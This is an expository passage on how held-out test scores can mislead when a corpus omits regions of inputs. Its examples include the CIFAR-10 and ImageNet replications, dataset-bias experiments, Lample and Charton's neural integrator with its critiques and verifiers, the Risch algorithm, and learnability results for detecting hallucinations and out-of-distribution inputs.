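Experiments in computer algebra show how large the hidden error can be. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition takes a set of polynomials and divides space into regions where none of them changes sign. It eliminates the variables one at a time, and the order can greatly affect the running time. In an example from *Revisiting Variable Ordering for Real Quantifier Elimination using Machine Learning* (Hester, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023), one order took 5 seconds and another took 93. Three variables can be ordered in six ways, and researchers have trained classifiers to pick the fastest order.

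del Río and England (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Mathematical Objects*, noticed that the usual collection of problems was lopsided. Of its 1,019 distinct problems, one order was fastest for 406 and another for only 51. Most of the problems came from a single theorem-proving program, which presumably named its variables in a regular way. The names are arbitrary, though. If someone swaps x₁ and x₂ throughout a problem, the fastest order changes by the same swap, and no new computation is necessary to find it.

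The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 815 of the problems and held out 204. They made a balanced version of the held-out set by renaming the variables at random. They also trained new classifiers on all six namings of each training problem. Guessing would be right 17 percent of the time.

| Classifier | Trained on the biased set, tested on the biased set | Trained on the biased set, tested on the balanced set | Trained on all six namings, tested on the balanced set |
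| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 51% | 21% | 55% |
| Decision tree | 53% | 31% | 55% |
| Support vector classifier | 48% | 23% | 48% |
| Random forest | 58% | 35% | 63% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 51% | 32% | 50% |

The classifiers trained on the biased set appeared to do well in the ordinary held-out test, partly because they had learned which answer was common. Always naming the most frequent order would have scored 39 percent on the biased test set and 15 percent on the balanced one. Del Río and England see little reason for users of the procedure to favour one order, so the balanced set is probably closer to the reasonable inputs.

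The names of the variables don't matter mathematically, but these classifiers had no inductive bias toward treating the variables alike, and the original corpus contained no evidence that they were interchangeable. Training on every naming supplied that information and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Hester and colleagues got similar results with a larger collection of 6,895 problems that included many near-copies. Their support vector machine scored 58.9 percent on held-out problems but 28.9 percent on a set of 41,370 that contained all six namings of each problem. That set includes the original problems, and without them the score falls to about 21 percent, not far above guessing.

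### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Renaming variables is a deliberate change. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) instead tried to build a new test set in the same way as the old one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, which its builders selected from a pool of 80 million. The researchers picked about 2,000 new photographs from the same pool, following the original instructions and matching the mix of search keywords within each class. The keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes was "stealth bomber", and a new set full of ordinary airliners would have been quite different. Widely used networks that had scored about 93 percent on the old test set scored about 85 percent on the new one.

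The team then did the same for ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy drops of 11 to 14 points, with the best network falling from 83 to 72 percent. The newest networks gained more accuracy on the new photographs than on the old ones. If the drops had come from researchers tuning their networks to the old photographs over years of competition on the same test sets, the newest networks should have gained less on the new ones.

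The team found a better explanation in how they had chosen the photographs. At least ten paid workers had judged whether each candidate matched its label, and the share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, all with correct labels. The set designed to match the original had an average selection frequency of 73 percent, and the networks' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. A second set, with a minimum frequency of 70 percent, averaged 85 percent, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third set used the photographs with the highest frequencies, which averaged 93 percent, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The rule for excluding disputed photographs therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

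*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then identified a flaw in the matching. The paper illustrates it with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their records match those of the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time from then on. Similarly, the new candidates for ImageNet were generally less clear than the originals, and a high selection frequency from ten workers was often just luck.

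Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph and found an average selection frequency of 85.2 percent for the original photographs and 80.7 percent for the new ones. When they reweighted the new photographs to remove this difference and corrected for the remaining noise, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

Most of the drop therefore came from a larger share of unclear photographs, the kind of difference that reweighting can handle. This reflects better on the networks but does little to make the test score a more reliable guide. A careful team trying to copy a corpus exactly ended up with a different mix of photographs, which lowered scores by about eight points before anyone had identified the difference, and an omitted region could differ from the corpus far more than that mix did.

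### When accuracy on one distribution predicts accuracy on another

The rebuilt test sets also supply the best argument for trusting held-out scores. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line predicted their new scores well. For ImageNet, with accuracies in percent, Recht and colleagues found

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

and for CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69 and the constant −72.7. A network that scored 90 percent on the original CIFAR-10 test set could therefore expect about 79 percent on the new one. If relationships like this were universal, a good held-out score would at least identify the best system for use elsewhere.

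The researchers offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Give each network a skill s and each photograph a difficulty τ, and suppose that the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy on the whole set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

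This rises with s for any μ and σ, so a harder test set lowers every system's score without changing the ranking. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the scores on any two test sets lie on a straight line. The model assumes that a single skill is enough for both sets and that the new photographs differ only in difficulty.

The pattern can fail when the new inputs call for something else. In the experiment by Hester and colleagues, the support vector machine had the highest held-out score of the five classifiers and the multi-layer perceptron the lowest, at 53 percent. On the renamed problems alone, by the same subtraction as before, the perceptron comes first with about 29 percent and the support vector machine last with 21. Five classifiers are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a ranking can reverse. Unanswerable inputs are a more extreme case, because systems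 that never decline all score zero on them, whatever their ranking on answerable inputs.

Using the line also requires knowing its slope and constant. Recht and colleagues obtained these by collecting and labelling photographs from the new distribution, but the builders lack such labelled examples for an omitted region.

### Telling datasets apart

If two corpora were both representative samples of the reasonable inputs, nobody could tell which one an example came from. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* by taking 1,000 photographs from each of twelve popular datasets and training a simple classifier to name the source. On new photographs it was right 39 percent of the time, when guessing would give 8 percent. The datasets had different purposes, which explains some of this, so they repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets.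 The classifier reached 61 percent, against 20 for guessing. One dataset had a disproportionate share of side views, and another had a disproportionate share of racing cars.

These differences also affected ordinary tasks. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find photographs containing cars and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs with cars above those without. Their scores averaged 53.4 percent when the training and test photographs came from the same dataset and 27.5 percent when they came from different ones.

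A dataset for detecting cars can include only a small sample of everything that isn't a car, so a detector trained on it may mistake unfamiliar objects for cars. When the researchers tested detectors on car-free pictures pooled from six datasets, performance fell by about 20 percent for three of the datasets. A system that must learn when to decline has a similar problem, because its training examples can cover only a few of the ways an input can be unanswerable.

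Bigger datasets have not solved the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three huge collections of internet images, using a million from each for training. A modern network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent. As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could memorise which training image belonged to which dataset, but it found no pattern that carried over to new images.

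Researchers have since used the method on more than everyday photographs. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to driving scenes, text and 15 collections of brain scans, and *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applies it to three collections of mammograms.

A high score on this test proves that at least one of the datasets is unrepresentative, but it doesn't identify which one or what it lacks. A low score is harder to interpret, because datasets with the same gaps also look alike. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, and the network scored above 80 percent on 16 of them. The other four all included both LAION and DataComp, which draw on the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Comparing these two datasets won't reveal what that archive lacks. Torralba and Efros noted that measuring a dataset's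 bias properly would require comparing it with the visual world, which only another dataset could represent.

### Splitting by source or place

Builders can learn more from a test by splitting the corpus along its natural divisions. With a collection of X-rays, for example, they can train on four hospitals and test on a fifth. If the program has learned to recognise the hospitals' scanners rather than the disease, its error will rise at the fifth hospital. A random split would hide this because images from every scanner would appear in both the training set and the test set.

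Such splits also deal with near-copies. Among the 5,599 algebra problems that del Río and England kept, many differed only in a single coefficient. Removing every problem whose six running orders produced the same numbers of regions as another problem's left 1,019. In a random split of the full collection, a program could do well on a test problem by memorizing a near-copy in the training set.

A split by source gives an estimate for new sources only if the sources in the corpus are a fair sample of them, and a corpus usually has few sources. Suppose the builders test a finished program at five randomly chosen hospitals, with 1,000 patients at each. To estimate how it will do at other hospitals, they have five observations rather than 5,000. Putting n = 5 into Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 61 percentage points. The bound is cautious, and the margin will be smaller if hospitals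 are much alike, but the builders would need a reason to think they are.

The other limit is that the split contains only sources already in the corpus. If all five hospitals turn away children, leaving out each hospital in turn will never show how the program does on a child. Something similar happened with the algebra problems in del Río and England's 2024 study, which divided them into five parts and kept problems from the same source together. The classifiers still looked as good as the rules human experts had devised, and some looked better, because the imbalance ran through the whole collection. The failure appeared only when the researchers renamed the variables, which they could do confidently because they knew from algebra what the right answers would be.

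## A worked example: a neural network that computes integrals

Integration is a good test case because anyone can check an answer by differentiating it, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that no answer exists. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) describes a neural network trained at Facebook AI Research to find integrals. On the paper's test, the network outperformed the leading commercial mathematics programs. But it could return only formulas, even for functions that have no integral of the required kind.

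### Why exp(x²) has no elementary integral

An integral of a function f is a function F whose derivative is f. Elementary functions are those built from arithmetic, exponentials, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Their derivatives are always elementary too, and can be found by fixed rules. Integration has no comparable rules. The function e^(x²) has an integral, but no elementary formula expresses it.

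The proof rests on a theorem that Joseph Liouville published in 1835. If a function has an elementary integral, the theorem says, then that integral contains only the ingredients of the function itself, plus perhaps some constant multiples of logarithms. An elementary integral of exp(x²) would therefore have to be q(x) · exp(x²), where q is one polynomial divided by another. Its derivative must equal exp(x²), which requires

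q′(x) + 2x · q(x) = 1

Suppose q is a polynomial of degree n. Then 2x · q has degree n + 1 and q′ has a lower degree, so q′ + 2x · q has degree at least 1 and cannot equal 1. If q has a denominator that is zero at some real or complex number, q grows without limit near that number and q′ grows faster still, so the two terms can't cancel. No rational function q satisfies the equation, so exp(x²) has no elementary integral.

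For 2x · exp(x²), the right side of the equation becomes 2x, and q = 1 solves it, so the integral is exp(x²). Therefore, one input can have an answer while a very similar one does not.

### Three ways to build the corpus

Lample and Charton treated integration as translation. They wrote each formula as a string of symbols with the operators first, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) became "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2". A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, read the string for a function f and wrote a string for its integral F one symbol at a time. It used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial strings at each step and produces a ranked list of candidates. When the beam size was 50, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the 50 candidates was correct.

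The researchers wanted a representative sample of functions but noted that some random problems, such as integrating exp(x²) or log(log(x)), have no solution. They therefore used three methods to generate functions together with their integrals, starting from random formulas with at most 15 operators.

Forward generation takes a random function and asks SymPy, a free computer algebra program, to integrate it. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function. Backward generation takes a random function F, differentiates it, and records the derivative as the problem and F as the answer. The last method uses integration by parts. For two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

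∫ F · g = F · G − ∫ f · G

If the collection contains the integral on the right, the formula gives the integral on the left. For example, with F = x and G = sin(x), the known integral of sin(x) gives the integral of x · cos(x), which is x · sin(x) + cos(x).

| Generator | Pairs | Average length of problem and answer, in symbols | What it can never produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 20 million | 19 and 50 | Functions that SymPy cannot integrate |
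| Backward | 40 million | 70 and 21 | Functions whose integral needs more than 15 operators |
| By parts | 20 million | 18 and 26 | Functions for which the integral on the right is not yet in the collection |

Both generation methods leave large gaps. SymPy could integrate only 30 percent of the backward test problems, so forward generation would miss most functions of that kind. Backward generation rarely or never produces some textbook exercises. The integral of x³ · sin(x) has 15 operators, the most the generator allows, so the generator is very unlikely to produce it. It can't produce the integral of x⁵ · sin(x), which is longer.

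None of the generators can produce a function without an elementary integral, so all 80 million training examples and all the test problems have an answer.

### Results within and across generators

Lample and Charton tested their networks on 5,000 held-out problems from each generator. The table gives the percentage solved with a beam of 50.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
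| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained network would have scored 99.7 percent on an ordinary held-out test, which would not have revealed that it failed on almost three-quarters of the forward problems. Lample and Charton explain that the network had learned that integrating tends to shorten a formula, which is true of backward problems but not of forward ones.

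Adding by-parts examples to the backward-trained network's training data doubled its score on forward problems, but the score rose above 90 percent only when forward examples were added. The forward-trained network solved 88.9 percent of the by-parts problems without training on any by-parts examples. Like forward problems, by-parts problems have short integrands and longer integrals.

The forward-trained network also solved some problems that its corpus had excluded by construction. SymPy fails on

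x² · (tan²(x) + 1) + 2x · tan(x) + 1

but the network found the integral, x² · tan(x) + x, having trained only on functions that SymPy can integrate. Such successes in an omitted region were limited, though. On the backward test the network solved 17.2 percent, against SymPy's own 30 percent. And Lample and Charton knew which of its answers to trust only because they could differentiate them.

The comparison with commercial software used 500 backward problems, because computer algebra had already solved every forward one. The network's first answer was right 98.4 percent of the time, rising to 99.6 percent with a beam of 50. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0 percent, Maple 67.4 percent and Matlab 65.2 percent. According to the abstract, the method outperformed commercial computer algebra systems.

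### Davis's narrower claim

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this an impressive accomplishment but thought that the claim needed heavy qualification. Differentiating a formula usually makes it much longer. The derivative of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), for instance, is

cos(sin(sin(sin(x)))) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(x)

The test therefore consisted mostly of very long functions with short integrals. Davis finds it understandable that Mathematica's makers had not given such problems much priority.

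In his restatement, the network beats Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complex functions of one variable whose integral is a much smaller elementary function, with no constants except the integers from −5 to 5. The condition on constants is a little too strict, because larger integers appear when the generator's formulas combine small ones. The rest of the restatement follows from how the test problems were built.

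Several kinds of problem fall outside the restated claim:

- The function sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x))) looks forbidding but always equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward and by-parts generators can't produce such disguises, and forward generation would do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its inputs and could not have solved these problems.
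- Mathematica can integrate some functions by using named non-elementary functions. The comparison counted such an answer as a failure, but every test problem had an elementary integral, so the wider search could only slow Mathematica down.
- High-school students learn to integrate 1/(x² + a²), where a is an unspecified constant. The network's training formulas contained no letter except x.

Davis also suspected that the network relied on incidental patterns in the software's output. The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors, and a given program will probably always write them in the same order. The training and test problems would share that order, so the test could not show whether the network could handle the other five orders.

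The most relevant criticism concerns functions with no elementary integral. A small change to a backward problem almost certainly produces such a function, and the network will return a wrong formula for it. Davis proposed imagining a test made of random, enormously complex functions. The network would get nearly all of them wrong. Mathematica would fail too, but it would presumably stop without an answer or run out of time, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer is worse than none would rank it far ahead.

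Davis concedes that integrating random enormous functions is an artificial problem, but points out that the problems the network was tested on were artificial too. He knew of no application that produces many complicated new functions of which a good share have elementary integrals.

### Failures on simple problems

Davis ran no experiments. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the published network that had trained on all three kinds of data. They gave it short problems like those people type into a calculator, with coefficients between 1 and 100, which covers nearly all the positive integers in the training data. They also gave it sums of problems it had already solved separately, which require no new calculus because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

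| Problem | First answer wrong | All 50 candidates wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k₁ · ln(k₂ · x) | 0% | 0% |
| k · x⁴² | 45.5% | 0% |
| k₁ · cos(k₂ · x) | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9% | 70.8% |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79.2% | 52.5% |

The network integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴² instead of (88/43) · x⁴³. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ but not their sum. Exponents that large were rare in its training data, which may explain some of the failures on powers. The sums of validation problems are better evidence, because Welleck and colleagues kept them within the lengths the network had trained on.

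The generators could have drawn many of these problems, so strictly speaking they aren't in an omitted region. But there are so many possible formulas that even 80 million examples include few of any particular simple type, and a random test set of 5,000 includes hardly any. A network can therefore be nearly perfect on that test and still fail nearly half the time on k · x⁴².

Welleck and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for failures by altering problems step by step. It found functions with no elementary integral, such as 169 · sin(4x)/x and variants of xˣ, for which the network still returned formulas. On one input, the network's output never ended. Because the program was looking for failures, its results don't measure how common failures are.

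### Near-copies and newer generators

Some of the held-out problems differed little from training problems. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Bartosz Piotrowski and colleagues replaced every number in the problems with the same placeholder and looked for test problems that now matched a training problem. Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) report in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* that when signs were also ignored, only 35 percent of the forward test problems, 75 percent of the backward ones and 24 percent of the by-parts ones remained unique. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* that such overlap casts doubt on the testing method.

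The overlap weakens the by-parts score most. It can't explain the network's win over Mathematica, which came on backward problems. Even if the network's first answer was right on every near-copy, it must have solved about 98 percent of the remaining problems to reach 98.4 percent overall. The failures on 88x⁴² also show that a near-copy doesn't guarantee success.

Barket and colleagues built a generator that avoids these patterns. It runs part of the Risch algorithm, a method for finding integrals that Robert Risch published in 1969, in reverse. Take a function of the form

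a(x) / (log(x) + 1)

where a is one polynomial divided by another. The algorithm shows that this has an elementary integral only if x · a(x) is constant. So 1/(x · (log(x) + 1)) has one, namely log(log(x) + 1), but 1/(log(x) + 1) does not. The generator picks a denominator and then solves for the numerators that meet the condition.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from this generator, the problem and answer differed in length by fewer than ten symbols in 86 percent, compared with 29 percent for forward generation and 9 percent for backward. After the team replaced the numbers with a placeholder, 97 percent of the sample was still unique. A network trained on such data could not rely on a simple rule about length. But the generator produces only functions that have elementary integrals, so it still leaves out the unanswerable ones.

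Problems collected by people are a more independent test, and the 2019 network did far worse on them than on its own test sets. Moreno Arcas (2026), in *Func-JEPA*, reran the network as a comparison for a new system. It solved between 97.5 and 99.5 percent of samples from its own three test sets, but 56.5 percent of 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and 28.0 percent of 200 problems from the Rubi collection, which draws on textbooks and papers. Moreno Arcas kept only problems that the new system could represent, so these figures don't describe the full collections.

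Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, has a test suite that grew partly out of users' requests and bug reports, so it gives some idea of what people ask an integration program to solve. Barket and colleagues found that both the function and its integral were elementary in only 8,174 of the suite's 47,745 examples, or 17 percent. The rest lie outside the task that Lample and Charton set, though they are not unsolvable.

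### How rare elementary integrals are

How much a corpus of solvable problems leaves out depends on how many functions are solvable. Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, approached this by listing every distinct function that a given set of operations can express with at most k symbols. Call this class 𝓕. The "integrability fraction" is

ρ(k) = (number of functions F in 𝓕 whose derivative F′ is also in 𝓕) / (number of functions in 𝓕)

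The table gives the fraction at the greatest length that Desmond reached for each set. Every set also includes arithmetic and powers.

| Further operations | Longest formula, in symbols | Integrability fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 3.5% |
| Square roots, squares and exponentials | 9 | 2.9% |
| Sine and cosine | 9 | 3.7% |
| Square roots, squares, exponentials and logarithms | 9 | 8.3% |
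| Logarithms | 8 | 17.4% |

Logarithms raise the fraction because the derivative of log(f) is f′/f. Differentiating removes the outer logarithm, and the result is often simple enough to be in the class already.

The share of functions that have an elementary integral could be higher or lower than these figures. The fraction counts answers rather than problems, so if x² and x² + 1 are both in the class, they count twice, although both are integrals of 2x. That makes the fraction larger than the share of problems with an answer in the class. But the fraction also misses functions whose elementary integrals are too long for the class or use an operation it lacks. Without logarithms, for example, the class can't express the integral of 1/x.

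The fraction also depends on the measure of length, and it covers only short formulas. But in the four sets where Desmond reached nine or ten symbols, it was falling at the longest lengths. This fits Davis's statement that most elementary functions, apart from extremely simple ones, have no elementary integral.

### Checking the answer by differentiation

A separate program, or verifier, can catch the network's wrong answers. It differentiates each candidate, subtracts the original function and tests whether the result is zero. For 88x⁴², the candidate 8x⁴³ has the derivative 344x⁴², so the verifier rejects it. The system returns a candidate that passes, or reports that it found no integral if none does. Lample and Charton used this check to score their network. Including it in the finished system lets the system abstain without training on unanswerable examples.

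Suppose someone submits 100 functions, of which five have elementary integrals, and the network finds four of those integrals. Without a verifier, the user gets four correct formulas and 96 false ones. With a verifier, the system instead reports that it found nothing for those 96 functions, but one of them does have an elementary integral, and the user can't tell which.

The verifier therefore removes false answers but doesn't help the network find correct ones. For 70.8 percent of Welleck and colleagues' sums of two powers, none of the 50 candidates was right, so a verified system would decline them just as it declines exp(x²). A longer list of candidates helps in some cases, but checking 50 candidates for each of 3,000 problems took more than two hours, compared with about five minutes for one candidate each.

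The test for zero can also fail. To accept a candidate, the verifier must show that two formulas, which may be long and look nothing alike, are equal. Davis noted that this requires a very powerful simplifier. Moreno Arcas found that a symbolic check rejected 29.5 percent of the reference solutions for one set of differential equations and 18.5 percent for another, and used a numerical check instead. Rejecting a wrong candidate is usually easier, because it is enough to find one point where the two functions clearly differ. Agreement at many points is strong evidence that they are equal, but doesn't prove it.

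Other researchers have the network choose the method and leave the mathematics to conventional software. Shafiq and colleagues describe a system that suggests the next textbook rule to apply. The software detects when a rule doesn't apply, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a wrong integral.

### Proving that no integral exists

The Risch algorithm can prove that a function has no elementary integral. It breaks a function into layers, such as a logarithm inside an exponential, and reduces the problem to equations like q′ + 2x · q = 1. It then either solves the equations and returns the integral, or shows that they have no solution.

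In practice, a program's failure to find an integral is weak evidence that none exists. The full description of the algorithm runs to more than 100 pages, and Lample and Charton noted that no current mathematical software implemented all of it. Desmond tried SymPy and Mathematica on 49,538 functions already known to have elementary integrals. SymPy failed on 4.9 percent and Mathematica on 4.1 percent in the first round. After longer runs with different settings, there were still 232 functions that neither could integrate, but FriCAS, a free program with a more complete version of the algorithm, solved 218 of them. Across all the sets of operations, Desmond found three functions that none of the six programs tested could integrate. One has the integral exp(x) · √(x + exp(−x)), which anyone can confirm by differentiating.

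Desmond's own paper shows how easily "none found" can be mistaken for "none exists". It lists exp(√x) among the classic functions with no elementary integral and reports that the search correctly found none. But 2 · (√x − 1) · exp(√x) is an integral of exp(√x), as differentiation confirms. That formula has ten symbols when written in the usual way, and the search for functions with exponentials stopped at nine symbols.

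Current language models can write "there is no elementary integral", and they are good at finding integrals. Desmond notes that they can identify the three that every program failed to solve. Neither ability shows that a model will make the negative claim only when it is true. Shafiq and colleagues point out that language models produce the steps of an integration without any check that the steps are correct.

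Desmond describes the Risch algorithm as a procedure that in principle decides whether any elementary function has an elementary integral, while Davis writes that no algorithm can decide this. These statements are compatible because the Risch algorithm must repeatedly test whether an expression equals zero, and in the late 1960s Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can do this for every elementary expression. Even a perfect implementation would therefore decide the question when those tests can be settled, but not in every case.

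Let c be an expression that is known to be constant, though nobody knows whether the constant is zero. The function c · exp(x²) has an elementary integral if c is zero, because the function is then zero everywhere, and has none otherwise. A method that could always decide whether an elementary integral exists could therefore always decide whether c is zero. Richardson's result rules this out, so an integration program that always stops and never returns a false answer must sometimes return "I don't know".

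## What can be proved about recognising unanswerable inputs

Richardson's result limits every integration program, whether people write it or a machine learns it. Learning theory has results about what a system can infer from examples in any task. Most treat the answerable inputs as a region and the unanswerable ones as everything outside it. If every training example is answerable, the system has to find the edge of the region using only examples from inside it.

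### Learning a boundary from one side

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could work out about a language from correct sentences alone. His model applies to sets of any kind. An opponent picks a set from a class that the learner knows, then lists its members in any order, with repeats allowed, so that every member appears eventually. The learner names a set after each item. It succeeds if, after some finite number of items, however large, it always names the right set.

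Suppose all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and either all of them are answerable or only finitely many are. The possible sets of answerable questions are then the infinite set of all questions and each of its finite subsets. A learner that always guesses exactly the questions it has seen will succeed on every finite set but never on the infinite one. A learner that always guesses the infinite set will succeed only when every question is answerable.

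Gold proved that no learner can succeed on the whole class. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the argument, which applies here as follows. The opponent lists question 1 repeatedly until the learner names {1}, then lists questions 1 and 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then adds question 3, and so on. If the learner never names the current finite set, the opponent keeps listing that set forever, and the learner fails on it. If the learner names each finite set in turn, every question eventually appears in the list, so the right answer is the infinite set, but the learner never settles on it.

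The proof makes no assumption about how the learner works, so it applies even to a learner that prefers simple rules or has a perfect memory. Johnson stresses this because critics had dismissed the theorem as a result about learners with no built-in preferences.

Labelled unanswerable questions remove the difficulty. Suppose the opponent must list every question and mark each one answerable or unanswerable. The learner can name the infinite set until it sees an unanswerable question, and from then on name the set of answerable questions it has seen so far. If only finitely many questions are answerable, the learner will eventually have seen all of them and at least one unanswerable question, so its answer will be correct from then on.

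In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of sets a learner can learn from positive examples alone. Every set L in the class must have a finite subset T, called a tell-tale, such that no set in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can name L without the risk that the true set is a smaller one inside L. In the class above, each finite set is its own tell-tale, but the infinite set has none, because any finite subset T is itself a smaller set in the class.

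Suppose instead that the questions are numbered in order of difficulty and the answerable ones are always 1 to n, for some n. The set {1, ..., n} has the tell-tale {n}, and a learner succeeds by guessing that every question up to the hardest it has seen is answerable. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a simpler test, due to Angluin, that is sufficient but not necessary. A class is learnable if each item belongs to only finitely many of its sets and a program can decide which items belong to which sets. This class of sets fails the simpler test because question 1 belongs to all of its infinitely many sets, but it passes the tell-tale test.

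Gold's opponent may choose an order that no corpus builder would use. For this reason Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a calculator can compute but doesn't affect the people who use one. But Gold's model makes the learner's task easier in two other ways. First, it sets no deadline. A deadline would make far more classes unlearnable, because the opponent could fill the list up to that point with items that two sets share. Second, the opponent's list eventually contains every answerable question, whereas a corpus with an omitted region never will, however long its builders collect.

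Even when a class is learnable, the learner does not generally know when it has reached its final answer. Lange and colleagues note that whether it has done so is undecidable in general.

### Detecting a language model's false statements

A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could learn to detect this from true statements alone. In their setup, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements the language model can produce. The detector knows a class of candidates for K, sees the members of K one by one, and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether every statement in G is in K.

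Detection is provably possible exactly when the class of candidates is learnable in Gold's sense. One direction of the proof is simple. A detector that has identified K can go through all statements in order and look for one that is in G but not in K.

The proof of the converse builds a learner from a detector. At each step, the learner keeps the candidates that contain every statement seen so far and runs the detector on each as if it were a language model's output. It then names the first candidate on its list that passes both checks. If a candidate lacks a true statement, the learner drops it when that statement appears. If a candidate contains every true statement and some false ones, the detector eventually flags it.

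The paper's example of the difficulty is mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. It states that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But this class is learnable, because each number has only finitely many divisors and so belongs to only finitely many candidates. A learner can name the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If K is the even numbers, that divisor eventually becomes 2 and stays there, and a detector can then flag a model that outputs 3.

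Karbasi and colleagues prove that if the examples also include false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every class whose members can be put in a numbered list. Their detector reports a hallucination once a statement labelled false turns out to be in G, and reports none until then.

In their view, this helps explain why human feedback has proved indispensable in training language models. The theorem does show that labelled errors can carry information that no number of correct examples supplies. But it assumes that every false statement eventually appears with its label. After any finite time, the detector's verdict of "no hallucination" means only that the model produces none of the errors labelled so far. If nobody labels errors in some area of knowledge, the detector will never find one there. The paper leaves open how many labels reliable detection needs.

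Producing true statements can be easier than recognising them. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that uses the same kind of list of positive examples. For any such class of infinite sets, some algorithm eventually produces only new members of the right set. It can keep to items that are safely inside the set, so it doesn't need to know where the set ends. A system could therefore eventually make only true statements and still be unable to tell whether another system does.

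### Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

Gold's model has no probabilities, so a low error rate can't be defined in it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a probabilistic version of the problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. A classifier trains on examples from one distribution, the in-distribution. At test time, an unknown share α of its inputs comes from an out-distribution that was absent from training. It must classify the in-distribution inputs and flag the others. With only one in-distribution class, this becomes one-class learning, where the only decision is whether an input belongs to that class.

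For a classifier h, write R_in(h) for its error rate on the in-distribution and R_out(h) for its error rate on the out-distribution. Its error rate on the mixture is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

The task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate that any classifier in its class could achieve. The same number of examples must be enough for every pair of distributions under consideration.

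Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable case must meet. For every α,

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

The right-hand side combines the best possible performance on the in-distribution with the best possible performance on the out-distribution, even if different classifiers achieve them. The condition holds only if a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to both.

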